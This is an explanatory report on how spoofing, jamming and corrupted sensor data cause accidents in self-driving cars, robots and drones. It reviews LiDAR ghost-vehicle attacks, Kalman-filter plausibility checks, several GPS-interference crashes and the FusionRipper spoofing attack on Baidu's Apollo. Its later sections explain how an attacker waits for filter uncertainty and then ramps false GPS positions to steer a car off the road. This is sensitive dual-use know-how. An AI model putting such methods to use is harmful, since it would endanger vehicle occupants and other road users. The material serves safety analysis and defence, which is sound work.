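# How cyberattacks and corrupted inputs cause accidents in autonomous vehicles and robots

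## How a corrupted input becomes a driving or flying decision

Autonomous vehicles, including self-driving cars, wheeled delivery robots and many drones, sense their surroundings and choose their own manoeuvres without a person continuously steering them. To do this, they rely entirely on data such as camera images, distance readings, satellite signals and messages on an internal network. If some of that data is false, a vehicle may brake for an obstacle that does not exist or steer out of its lane, even when every component works as designed.

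A corrupted input is false data caused by either an attacker or an unintended fault, such as a dirty lens or a software bug. Grouping the two makes sense when studying accidents, because an attack can combine with an ordinary weakness, such as a badly set alarm or a tired operator, to cause a crash the attacker did not plan.

### From sensors to motion

Cars, ground robots and drones mostly share one processing chain. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, follows this chain from end to end. It begins with the sensors. Cameras record images, LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. A receiver for GPS or another satellite-navigation system computes a position, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation.

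Perception software turns this data into a list of objects and their motion. Localisation software estimates where the machine is. In a car, perception includes tracking, which links detections in successive frames (single images or LiDAR scans) into the path of a single object. Prediction software extrapolates the paths of other road users a few seconds ahead, the planner chooses the next manoeuvre, and the controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

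Cars, ground robots and drones depend on different parts of the chain. A car must determine which lane it is in, so it compares its sensor data with a detailed map and relies heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Ground robots and drones usually work in less orderly places. They get a rough position from satellites or from a map of free and occupied space, add data from wheel sensors and IMUs, plan a path to a known goal, and change the path when an unexpected obstacle appears. A drone must also keep itself upright. The low-level controllers in PX4, an open-source autopilot, run about 400 times a second, so a false rotation reading can affect the rotors within a few milliseconds.

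A localisation error also puts other road users in the wrong place on the map. The car's sensors locate them relative to the car, and software then uses the car's own estimated position to place them on the map. Prediction and planning then use these wrong positions.

### Three ways in

An attacker can falsify data at the sensor, inside the machine's computers, or in messages that arrive from elsewhere.

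Attacks on sensors use physical signals. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates indirect attacks on perception, which alter the scene, from direct ones, which inject a signal into the sensor. Indirect attacks include marks on the road surface, patterns projected onto signs and clothing designed to defeat a detector. Direct attacks include aiming laser pulses at a LiDAR or infrared light at a camera. An attacker can also jam a radio signal, drowning it out so that the receiver loses it, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A jammed satellite receiver usually stops giving a position or gives a visibly poor one, so the software has a sign that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed receiver can go on producing positions that look normal.

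Intrusion is unauthorised access to a system's software or internal network. The sensor measures the world correctly, but the intruder changes the data afterwards, which requires no transmitter. One weak point is the middleware, the layer that carries messages between the programs on board. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is the most common middleware for autonomous vehicles. Curran and colleagues note that it does not authenticate messages or the programs that join the system, so an intruder can pass off old sensor messages as current ones. ROS 2 adds access controls, but they can fail when permission files are out of date.

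The remaining route is through data sent to the machine from outside, such as messages from other vehicles or traffic signals. Curran and colleagues recommend more of this sharing, since data from a nearby vehicle can help one whose own sensors have failed or come under attack. But the receiving vehicle then depends on senders it cannot check, which may be faulty or deliberately sending false data. Zhang and colleagues review such schemes as defences and raise the same concern about trust.

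### Why an attack looks like a fault

The planner receives each reading as a number or a labelled box, with no record of who produced it. A satellite position that is two metres off may come from a spoofer or from signals bouncing off buildings. A blurred image may come from sound that disturbs the camera's stabiliser or from rain on the lens. Attackers can forge civil satellite signals convincingly because the signal formats are public. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation data as an operational service, and a suitable receiver can use the signature to check where the data came from. The signature does not prevent jamming, and laser reflections and painted lines have no signature to check.

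Fault tolerance can also help hide an attack. Real sensors constantly miss things, so trackers retain an object through a few missed detections, and filters smooth out sudden jumps in readings. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by keeping the errors small enough. Zhang and colleagues grade attacks partly by intensity, and their lowest grade includes errors "indistinguishable from benign faults". Curran and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, that drivers with no ill intent sometimes have to act in ways that surrounding vehicles could mistake for an attack.

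Telling an attack from an ordinary fault matters most when the machine detects that it cannot continue normally and must choose a fallback, such as stopping or pulling over. A car that stops because mud covers its LiDAR has probably done the right thing. But if an attacker is trying to make the car stop in a fast lane, stopping there causes the harm.

### Fusion and the plausibility check

Sensor fusion is the main protection against a single bad sensor. A common method is the Kalman filter, and for a single quantity, say a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, the filter's update fits on one line:

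new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical error. K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves toward the new measurement. When the old estimate is good (small P) or the sensor is noisy (large R), K is small and the measurement gets little weight.

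Suppose the filter places the car exactly on the lane centre with a typical error of 0.2 metres, so P is 0.04. Satellite readings have a typical error of 1 metre, so R is 1. If a false reading puts the car 1.5 metres to the left, K is 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.04, and the estimate moves by only 6 centimetres. Now suppose the other sensors have been performing poorly and the typical error of the estimate has grown to 1 metre, so P is 1. K becomes 0.5, and the same false reading moves the estimate by 75 centimetres. P changes constantly, growing as the car moves and small errors accumulate, and shrinking to (1 − K) × P with each update.

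Many systems add a plausibility check before the update. If nothing is wrong, the gap between the measurement and the old estimate should have a variance of P + R. The software can therefore divide the gap by the square root of P + R and discard the measurement if the result exceeds a limit, for example 3. With that limit, the software in the first case above rejects gaps larger than about 3.1 metres, so a sudden jump of 5 metres fails the check. In the second case, it accepts gaps of up to about 4.2 metres. When the old estimate is more uncertain, the filter rejects fewer false readings and gives more weight to those it accepts.

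Designers cannot simply tighten the limit, because a tighter limit discards more good readings. If the noise is normally distributed, a limit of 3 standard deviations discards about one good reading in 370, or one every 37 seconds for a sensor that takes ten readings a second. A limit of 2 discards one every couple of seconds. If the noise is not normally distributed, the errors in good readings can be larger, and more of those readings can be discarded.

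A deeper weakness is that the check measures the size of an error but not its source. The filter is designed for errors that average out to zero, but a spoofer can send errors that all point the same way and grow slowly, keeping each one within the limit while gradually shifting the estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of satellite spoofing, including an attack on a car's fused position in which the attacker waits for moments when the satellite reading can override better sensors. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the same check may start rejecting correct readings from the other sensors.

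Fusing detected objects is less straightforward than fusing positions. If the LiDAR data contains a car where the camera shows empty road, the software must resolve the conflict, and current designs often leave this to a neural network trained on both kinds of data. Engineers then have no quantity as simple as K for predicting which sensor's data will prevail.

### Tracing an error to a physical effect

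Fooling one component therefore does not necessarily cause an accident. Safety depends on the end-to-end effect, a change in the machine's physical behaviour. To work out which errors cause such a change, Zhang and colleagues drew what they call a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack in their survey.

The nodes of the graph are attacks (a laser aimed at a LiDAR), errors inside the system (a false detection, a wrong position, a bad plan) and physical impacts (hard braking, a collision, leaving the road). Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before an error can pass along it. An arrow may start from several nodes at once. For example, a pedestrian disappears from the fused picture only if the camera and the LiDAR both miss the pedestrian, or if only one misses the pedestrian and that sensor dominates the fusion.

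Whether a condition holds depends on attributes of the error. Precision is how well the attacker controls which error appears. It is low if the error is uncontrolled, medium if the attacker can aim for a particular error but with considerable uncertainty, and high if the control is reliable. Continuity is how steadily the error lasts, from a single frame (low) to every frame (high). An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames rates medium at best. Distance is how far the error appears from the victim. A close error requires an immediate response, a medium one will matter shortly, and a far one has no direct influence. The scheme also covers intensity and whether the victim and the injected error are moving or changing.

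In the survey's worked example, an attacker creates a ghost vehicle by firing laser pulses timed to look like genuine reflections. These add a cluster of false points to the LiDAR scan, and the detector reports a car ahead. This false detection can lead directly to an accident if it causes the planner to choose hard braking. However, the ghost must appear close to trigger hard braking, and close objects are difficult to fake. A real car a few metres away returns a dense cloud of points, whereas a spoofing laser can inject only a limited number over a narrow angle. Zhang and colleagues consider objects nearer than 5 metres hard to fake against modern sensors and robust detectors.

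The other path goes through tracking and prediction, and it doesn't require false points close to the bumper. In another example with invented figures, a car is travelling at 15 metres a second, and a ghost 24 metres ahead in the next lane is moving forward at 7 metres a second and drifting towards the car's lane at 1.2. In three seconds, the car will cover 45 metres. The ghost will be at the same 45-metre mark and will have moved 3.6 metres sideways, about one lane's width. The prediction module extrapolates both motions, the planner finds a collision three seconds away, and the car brakes immediately.

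The extra distance requires greater continuity. An error needs medium continuity to corrupt tracking and high continuity to corrupt prediction, and the ghost has to move plausibly from frame to frame. A tracker can turn medium continuity into high by bridging the gaps in a flickering detection. Zhang and colleagues judge this second path the more feasible with existing equipment. On both paths, sensor fusion must still accept the false LiDAR detection even though the camera shows an empty lane.

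Whether an attacker can create a ghost vehicle depends on the detector as well as the laser. *On the Semantic AI Security in CPS*, a 2022 talk by Chen on the security of self-driving cars, describes an attempt in which fake points at various angles and in various shapes produced no fake obstacles in the output of a leading LiDAR detection model. The research team then computed patterns of points that exploited the model's weaknesses while staying within what a laser could inject. The success rate for faking a vehicle just in front rose from 0 to 75 per cent, reportedly causing emergency braking or a permanent stop. That work dates from 2019, and the later doubts about close ghosts concern newer sensors and sturdier detectors, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

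### What the survey found

Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers, mainly from security, software, machine-learning and robotics venues between 2015 and 2025. Their table of attacks includes 59 on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only 4 of these under sensor fusion. This is a large gap in the evidence because vehicles widely use fusion.

Some of the other 55 would probably fail, since an object that a laser erases from the LiDAR scan may still be visible to the camera, but the figure does not show that all of them would. Researchers have beaten fusion in experiments, once with a physical object designed to escape both camera and LiDAR, and once by corrupting only the LiDAR data, in a region chosen so that the LiDAR dominated the fused result. Nobody knows whether most published attacks would beat fusion. Curran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year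 earlier in a broader review. They found that some papers count a single misclassification as success, others count getting past a popular defence, and few establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous.

All three attributes pose practical obstacles for attackers. Weather, lighting and ignorance of the victim's equipment reduce precision, and one proposed attack assumes access to the victim's LiDAR image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. For continuity, one study of prediction attacks found that sustaining the error over six frames was substantially harder than producing it in one. Distance also limits attacks that aim lasers or strong light at cameras, because a nearby object fills more of the image with detail that is hard to distort.

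Much of the literature also tests attacks on simplified systems, and small design choices in real systems can change the result. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, uses its vulnerable neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise predicts from the lanes. It may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that a victim vehicle predicts the parked car will pull out, but according to the survey, Apollo would make no prediction for a stationary car.

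A false obstacle straight ahead or a position estimate that drifts towards the kerb has an obvious effect on the planner, but some errors cause harm only in particular scenes. A late detection or a misread sign matters only with certain combinations of speeds and road layout, so an attacker has to create such a scene or wait for one. Planner attacks that use harmless-looking roadside objects also depend on the scene.

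These findings mostly suggest that attackers are at a disadvantage, but a set of small experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggests otherwise. They took recorded driving data from nuScenes, a public dataset, and fed errors into a chain of research software for detection, tracking and prediction. In one trial, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the original car and started a new track, which had too little history for the software to predict the car's path. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fused output missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the position of the car carrying the sensors led the predictor to forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

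All of these errors can occur without an attacker. An overloaded processor can delay a data stream, and detectors can mislabel objects on their own. The experiments used recordings and did not include a planner or brakes, so they show that the errors reach the prediction stage but not what a real car would then do.

The graphs have limits that affect how reliable the findings are. Two experts independently drew each one by hand and then reconciled their differences. Fifteen outside specialists then each reviewed a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The method ranks attributes as low, medium or high and does not estimate the probability of a crash.

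The survey also assumes the modular chain described above. It leaves out driving systems in which one neural network goes from camera image to steering command, and systems built on large general-purpose models, where there may be no separate tracker or planner to draw as a node. It covers only attacks on the sensors of a single vehicle and excludes network attacks. That last exclusion matters a great deal, because an attacker already inside the software has much less trouble with precision, continuity and distance than one who has to aim a laser at a moving car. Curran and colleagues cite a case in which code injected into firmware altered incoming sensor data, causing emergency braking or collisions in Apollo 7.0, both with LiDAR alone and with camera and LiDAR fused.

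## The 2012 Incheon drone crash and other accidents under satellite-navigation interference

An attacker can jam satellite navigation without breaking into a system or aiming carefully. The signals are very weak when they reach a receiver, so one strong transmitter can block reception across a wide area, including on aircraft and ships that are not the intended targets. Militaries jam these signals regularly, so the evidence includes real accidents as well as laboratory work. The evidence from accidents is often poor because militaries also run many of the inquiries and publish little of what they find.

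### The crash at Incheon

On 10 May 2012, during a test for South Korea's military, a Camcopter S-100 unmanned helicopter from the Austrian company Schiebel flew into its control van in Incheon, a port city west of Seoul. AFP's *Spy drone crash kills engineer in S. Korea* (2012), citing a police spokeswoman, reports that the crash killed a 50-year-old Schiebel engineer and injured two South Koreans. The fire destroyed the van, but six other people in and around it escaped unhurt. An official in a nearby building reported seeing the aircraft circle overhead and then the van in flames in an empty lot.

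North Korea had been jamming GPS in the region since 28 April. South Korean officials traced the signals to the border town of Kaesong, according to AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming*, and the interference disrupted flights into both of Seoul's airports. sUAS News (2012), a drone news site, reported that it affected 618 Korean and 48 foreign passenger planes, and that a coast-guard helicopter had to abandon a take-off at Gimpo airport on the day of the crash. But the jamming was intermittent, and nobody knew whether the jammer was on when the S-100 crashed, according to *Avionics GPS Loss Preceded Fatal Drone Crash*, which appears to reprint a *New Scientist* article.

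The fullest account of the flight comes from Schiebel, in a statement quoted by Marks (2012) in *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash*. The company said that the aircraft lost GPS but should have been able to fly and return safely without it, because it carried several inertial measurement units. Schiebel said that "incorrect handling and omissions" over a number of minutes then led to the crash, and that the operators did not properly follow the emergency procedures. The two remote pilots worked for one of Schiebel's South Korean partners. The engineer who died was assisting them and, the company said, was not in control of the aircraft.

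### Competing accounts of the cause

Schiebel's account clears its own product and blames another company's pilots, so it should be checked against flight data, but little survived. AIN reported that the fire had burned the recorders on the aircraft and in the ground station. The loss of GPS is fairly well supported, although Schiebel is the main source for that too. Shephard Media's *Heli-Pacific 2012* (2012) reported that Schiebel's managing director, Neil Hunter, had confirmed at a conference on 23 May that the loss helped create the conditions for the crash.

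Altair, a Polish defence publication, reported that an analysis of the flight had found a malfunction in the satellite link, which Seoul blamed on North Korean interference. Seoul also thought that relying on inertial navigation alone greatly limited what the drones could do. In 2013 a South Korean member of parliament, Song Young-keun, claimed that the S-100 could not withstand long periods of jamming, according to *Austrian Spy Drone Vulnerable to GPS Jamming* (2013). Schiebel and its customer therefore disagreed about whether the inertial backup was good enough, and nobody has published test results that would settle the question.

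Almost no evidence supports the more specific claim that faulty inertial software contributed to the crash. The claim appears in the web address of a post by 3D Robotics on the hobbyist site DIY Drones, but the post only reproduces the *New Scientist* report, in which nobody mentions a software fault.

South Korea does not appear to have published an investigation report on the crash. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 196544*, a user-written database entry, has a rating that means investigators have completed a report. But the source it lists is the sUAS News article from the day after the crash, whose author warned that blaming jamming was "jumping the gun somewhat".

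Some later papers leave out that caution. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, lists the Incheon crash simply as a GPS jamming attack by an unknown attacker. The public evidence shows only that the drone lost GPS in a region where North Korea had been jamming GPS signals, and that it hit the van some minutes later. Jamming is the most likely reason the drone lost GPS, but nobody has shown that North Korea was aiming at the drone or knew it was there.

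### Why losing GPS should not be enough

A helicopter does not need GPS to stay upright. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers can keep it level, but without satellites it gradually loses track of where it is. An inertial unit can carry the position forward by adding up measured accelerations to get speed, then adding up speed to get distance. Small errors add up in the same way. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, then after t seconds:

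position error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. (This value of b is invented, and Schiebel's units may have been much better.) For the first few seconds the backup is nearly as good as GPS. After several minutes it may still get the aircraft back to the right general area, but it is too inaccurate for flying safely near an occupied van.

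The "number of minutes" in Schiebel's statement gave the pilots time to recover the aircraft, but an uncorrected position estimate could also drift during that time. Intermittent jamming could add to the error, because a poor satellite reading received between bursts can easily shift the estimate of a Kalman filter that has gone minutes without a fix. Whether any of this happened at Incheon is unknown, because no public account includes the aircraft's estimated position or the pilots' commands.

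In Schiebel's account, the death happened because the drone lost its GPS position, the response over several minutes failed to bring it down safely, and a crewed van was close enough to hit. If the van had been somewhere else, the same GPS loss and the same mistakes might have destroyed only the drone.

Investigators have described similar combinations more clearly in two accidents whose reported causes do not include jamming. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large US military drone, crashed into Lake Ontario in November 2013. The US Air Force's investigation board found that the drone's GPS and inertial navigation had both failed while the autopilot was receiving invalid attitude data (which way the aircraft is tilted), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*. Without valid attitude data, the autopilot could not keep control.

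AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a bulletin from Britain's air-accident investigators, describes the other accident, which involved an experimental drone in Britain. The operator was testing a module that handled both visual navigation and the logic for falling back to alternatives such as GPS. Because the module controlled the fallback, a fault in it stopped the drone from switching to another source. The ground operator deliberately ended the flight once it was clear that the drone had not strayed over a populated area.

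Losing GPS can be enough to crash a small commercial drone, which often has less to fall back on than the S-100 did. Most of these drones either navigate by GPS alone or lack inertial sensors good enough for extended flight without it, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Jamming also undermines their usual fallbacks, since returning home requires GPS and hovering keeps the drone inside the jammed area, where it may drift with the wind if it has no other way to hold its position.

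### Later losses in South Korea

South Korea has lost other drones near the border since then. A navy S-100 took off at 1:17 p.m. on 7 April 2024 and fell into the Yellow Sea near Yeonpyeong Island a little over an hour later. The crash became public only in September 2025, when the office of Kang Dae-sik, a member of parliament, blamed North Korean jamming. RNT Foundation's *North Korean GPS jamming caused military drone crash* (2025) reproduces part of an NK News report on the crash. The excerpt does not explain what the inertial units did, which matters because the manufacturer had said the S-100 that crashed in 2012 should have coped with the interference.

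The better-known loss occurred on 2 November 2024, when a Heron, a much larger Israeli-made reconnaissance aircraft, crashed in Yangju, north of Seoul, while returning from a mission near the border. The military lost contact at about 2 a.m. and recovered the wreck 15 hours later, according to EurAsian Times' *Israeli Drone Crashes Near North Korea!*. Officials first blamed a mechanical failure.

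In February 2025 the South Korean broadcaster Channel A reported that a military investigation had found a different cause. Korea Daily's *South Korean reconnaissance drone crashed after North Korean GPS attack* (2025) reports that the Heron was flying at 600 metres when jamming from a site about 56 kilometres away caused its navigation system to register 3,000 metres. The aircraft began descending to land based on the false altitude and hit the ground. If this account is right, the autopilot began a descent that would have been normal from 3,000 metres, and the aircraft crashed because its altitude reading was 2,400 metres too high.

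A steady false altitude looks more like spoofing than jamming, although a partly jammed receiver can also produce badly wrong positions. Aircraft can also measure altitude from air pressure, and comparing that reading with the satellite altitude should expose an error of that size. The published accounts don't mention whether the Heron made this comparison or how its inertial backup performed. Either the other sensors also failed or the software prioritized the satellite altitude over them, and these two faults would need quite different repairs.

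The finding is also less certain than the headlines suggest. NK News' *North Korean GPS jamming blamed for crash of South Korean military drone* (2025) attributed it to local media reports and noted that the defence ministry played them down. Defense Mirror's *South Korean Surion Helicopter Destroyed After Collision with Israeli Heron Drone* reported instead that investigations into Heron incidents in 2018 and 2024 had ruled out external interference. We cannot tell which account is correct without the investigation report.

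Jamming near a crash does not prove that it caused the crash. On 17 March 2025, four months after the earlier crash in Yangju, another Heron veered off while landing at a military airfield in the city and destroyed a parked helicopter. The timing and location made a GPS attack easy to suspect. An army committee reviewed the flight recordings, airfield camera footage and flight data, and concluded that two gusts of wind had thrown the drone off during an emergency automatic landing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cause of Army Drone and Helicopter Collision Accident Identified as 'Sudden Gust'*.

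### Crewed ships and aircraft

Most field evidence on interference comes from vehicles with people aboard. *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021) reports that South Korean officials counted 254 ships with GPS interruptions over 16 days during a North Korean jamming campaign in 2012, and that jamming from five North Korean sites affected more than 700 ships over five weeks in 2016. Kelleher (2025) gives 39 jamming incidents in South Korea in 2023 and 578 in 2024. Elsewhere, the rate at which airliners lost satellite signals rose by 65 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, according to airline-industry figures cited by the training company FlightSafety.

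These are counts of disruptions, few of which end in accidents, largely because crews have other ways to find their position. Crews do not always succeed, however. The crewed container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah in May 2025, and analysts of ship-tracking data suspected GPS interference. Tracking data can show that a ship's reported position was false, but not why the crew failed to notice or correct it.

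In the Korean campaigns, the jammer's operators intend to cause disruption but need not be targeting any particular ship or drone. Steering a chosen vehicle requires spoofing and more preparation. In a 2013 demonstration, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used spoofing to lead a yacht onto a track hundreds of metres from the intended one. Interference can also come from a country's own authorised tests, which are not meant to harm anyone nearby.

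One such test probably caused the GPS outages that seven ships reported between 11 p.m. and midnight on 29 January 2026 as they approached the Port of Long Beach, California. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) found sudden jumps in the positions that ships broadcast automatically to each other. One container ship briefly appeared to exceed 100 knots and a tanker to exceed 30. Local Coast Guard personnel said a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward think the test was at the Point Mugu Sea Range, but they say the data don't make this certain. The night was clear and all the ships reached port safely. On an uncrewed ship, software would have to handle the interference instead of a crew. A check that rejects positions implying speeds above a fixed limit would catch the container ship's 100 knots, but a limit set for fast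 vessels in general could miss the tanker's 30.

Four people died on 14 May 2026 when a crewed air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during another authorised jamming exercise. The King Air was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso on a moonless night. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US accident investigators, records that the pilots told air traffic control just after midnight that they had lost GPS. The controller gave them headings to fly, and a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming. At 00:08 the crew reported seeing Ruidoso and received clearance for a visual approach, which made them responsible for avoiding terrain. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. Five minutes later the aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains, which lay between it and the airport.

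After losing GPS, the pilots asked to use the airport's instrument landing system, which works from ground transmitters, but they may not have been allowed to use it. According to its chart, that approach is prohibited when crews cannot get the local air-pressure setting for their altimeters, and the airport's automated weather station was out of service. The NTSB has not determined whether the crew had the setting from elsewhere, or why they chose to fly visually. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026), John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, and he wondered how a crew who could see the runway could fail to see the mountain. On a moonless night, pilots may be able to see a lit town but not the dark ridge in front of it.

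In August 2026 the NTSB said it had not yet determined a probable cause of the crash or any contributing factors, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) goes further, describing jamming as a factor the NTSB has already identified. It also gives a plausible explanation for the jamming from Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range. He said that some of these tests involve spoofing, and that the Army surrounds the range with powerful jammers so that the false signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably encountered this jamming. The policy makes sense because losing GPS outright is usually safer than trusting a false position, but it still leaves a crew without GPS at night in the mountains.

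### Proposed remedies

Better receivers would reduce outages. Humphreys notes that certified aviation receivers rely heavily on a single GPS frequency and often contain technology more than ten years old. Kelleher wants South Korea to require receivers that use several countries' satellite systems on aircraft and on ships above 500 tons. Equipment may have made a difference on the New Mexico flight, where a separate tracking device kept recording GPS positions until the end even though the crew had lost GPS, but the NTSB has not explained why. Special antennas can also reduce the signal arriving from a jammer's direction, and AIN reported in 2012 that Raytheon UK had developed one small enough for drones and light helicopters. A powerful jammer that covers several frequencies can still overcome a better receiver.

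The main candidate for a source of position that doesn't depend on satellites is eLoran, a system of ground transmitters that South Korea is building. Kelleher gives its accuracy as 20 metres and proposes expanding it from three stations to eight by 2027, for about $200 million more. That accuracy is enough to keep a ship in a shipping lane or bring a drone back to the right field, but not to land a helicopter safely beside a van. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups, argues that ground signals would almost certainly have saved the S-100 lost in 2024. That claim is hard to judge without knowing why the aircraft's inertial backup didn't save it.

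Alerts are cheaper, but they help only if people see them and can act on them. Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners off California did not know about the test, despite its published schedule. The air-ambulance crew did receive a warning in their briefing, but it covered every flight within 240 nautical miles of the range at 10,000 feet, for several hours each night. A warning that broad gives pilots little idea of when or where they will lose GPS. Fishing crews reported panic during interference in June 2025, and Kelleher proposes that South Korea's military release jamming locations in real time.

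Crews also need practice at flying and sailing without GPS. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Taylor (2025) exposed student pilots to spoofing in a simulated Cessna, arguing that most research covers the technology and neglects the people who have to spot the deception. After the New Mexico crash, the US Department of the Interior issued a safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), telling crews to know their minimum safe altitudes, compare their position with other instruments and landmarks, and report interference to air traffic control at once.

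Much of that advice assumes a pilot who can look outside. The same bulletin warns drone operators that interference may disable autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance, the return-to-home function and the geofence (the software boundary that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas). An operator who plans to rely on these functions after losing GPS may lose them at the same moment. Before take-off, the operator therefore has to choose a way to bring the drone down that needs none of them, and has to keep people away from anywhere it might drift before it lands.

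## Satellite spoofing against a self-driving car that combines several sensors

A self-driving car with no backup driver must locate itself on its map to within centimetres. Most designs do this by fusing GPS with an IMU and a LiDAR locator, software that matches the latest laser scan to the map. Many researchers believed fusion would also defeat GPS spoofing, because the other sources would outweigh a false satellite position.

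In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether combining sensors protects a self-driving car from satellite spoofing. They found that it does most of the time, but fails for short periods when the other sources of position data become uncertain for reasons unrelated to an attack. Their attack, FusionRipper, waits for one of these periods. On recorded driving data, it moved the position estimate far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts. They did not test it on a real car.

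### How much fusion helps

The main target was the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo. Baidu had tested it on a fleet of cars and reported an error of 5.4 centimetres, the lowest among 18 papers on fused localisation from two years of leading robotics conferences. The software is built around a Kalman filter, as were the systems in 14 of those papers. The filter receives a GPS position once a second and a LiDAR position five times a second, and uses IMU readings to track the car's motion in between.

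Shen and colleagues first searched each stretch of ten GPS readings for the false positions that would push the car's position estimate furthest sideways. In an artificial recording with no sensor noise, even the most effective sequence moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. The plausibility check limited the first false reading to a shift of about 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR readings then corrected the error before the next GPS reading arrived.

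In a real four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, the largest possible error was still under 50 centimetres in 71 per cent of the ten-second stretches. But in 14 per cent it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. Towards the end of those stretches, the plausibility check was rejecting the LiDAR positions, so the position estimate followed the false GPS readings. The team called this the take-over effect.

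To find the cause, they compared stretches with and without a take-over. Take-overs were linked to two conditions, uncertainty in the filter's own estimate at the start and high uncertainty reported by the LiDAR locator. Both can arise without an attacker, because rain, fog or an out-of-date map makes laser scans harder to match, and GPS signals are often noisy. The team found no statistically significant link with the IMU readings, but later researchers disputed that result.

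### A worked example

The filter's update formula shows how a take-over begins. Suppose a spoofer sends a GPS position 1 metre to the right of the car's true position, and the variance of GPS readings, R, is 1 m². If LiDAR matching has been working well, the variance of the filter's position estimate, P, might be 0.04 m². The filter then moves its estimate towards the GPS position by a fraction K, about 0.04, of the gap between them. This shifts the estimate about 4 centimetres, and the next few LiDAR readings remove most of that shift.

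If LiDAR matching has been poor for a while, P might have grown to 1 m². K is then 0.5, and the same false reading moves the estimate by 50 centimetres.

The false reading passes the plausibility check in both cases. The check divides the 1-metre gap by the square root of P + R, which gives 0.98 when the estimate is good and 0.71 when it is poor. According to Shen and colleagues, the usual limit is 3.841 for the square of this ratio, or about 1.96 for the ratio itself. The reading passes by a wider margin when the estimate is poor, which is also when it does more damage.

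The same check can later reject a correct reading. Suppose the spoofer keeps increasing the error until the estimate is 1.5 metres from the car's true position. P has fallen to 0.4 m² because the filter has accepted the false readings as valid. The LiDAR locator then recovers and reports the true position with a typical error of 20 centimetres, so its R is 0.04 m². Dividing the 1.5-metre gap by the square root of 0.44 gives about 2.3, which is over the limit, so the filter discards the correct reading. A false GPS reading 2 metres from the true position is only 50 centimetres from the estimate, so it passes easily.

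### How correct steering takes the car out of its lane

The controller tries to keep the car in the centre of its lane, and Apollo's corrects the steering about 100 times a second. If the position estimate for a centred car is 50 centimetres too far right, the controller steers left until the estimated position is in the centre. The car is then actually 50 centimetres left of centre, even though the controller worked correctly.

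A small error can be dangerous. With the car and lane widths that Shen and colleagues used, a car on a local road touches the lane line when it is about 30 centimetres off centre. At 90 centimetres it has crossed the shoulder and left the road, and at 2.4 metres it is entirely in the neighbouring lane. Highway lanes and shoulders are wider, so a car there has to drift about 1.9 metres to leave the road.

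The car's cameras and LiDAR may be able to detect the edge of the road, but in designs like Apollo's the perception software only detects obstacles. Localisation alone determines where the car is on the road. Emergency braking can help if there is a barrier ahead, but a car that has stopped in the oncoming lane can still be hit.

### The attack and its success rates

An attacker outside the car cannot see when the filter is uncertain, so in FusionRipper the attacker tests for it by following the car and sending GPS positions with a small, constant sideways error. Most of the time the car barely moves sideways. If it drifts towards the lane line by more than a well-designed car should in normal driving, the filter is probably giving the false readings too much weight. The attacker then rapidly increases the error to cause a take-over.

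The team tested this on the Sunnyvale recording and on five recordings from a dataset by the South Korean university KAIST, three from local roads and two from highways. The KAIST data lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR locator needs, so the team supplied perfectly accurate LiDAR positions instead. This made the attack harder, as did choosing the local recordings on which the filter was most certain.

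In every recording, an attack lasting up to two minutes pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road from at least 97 per cent of starting points, and into the oncoming lane from at least 91.3 per cent. Success took about half a minute on average. With a 30-second limit, the average success rate was still above 75 per cent for both goals.

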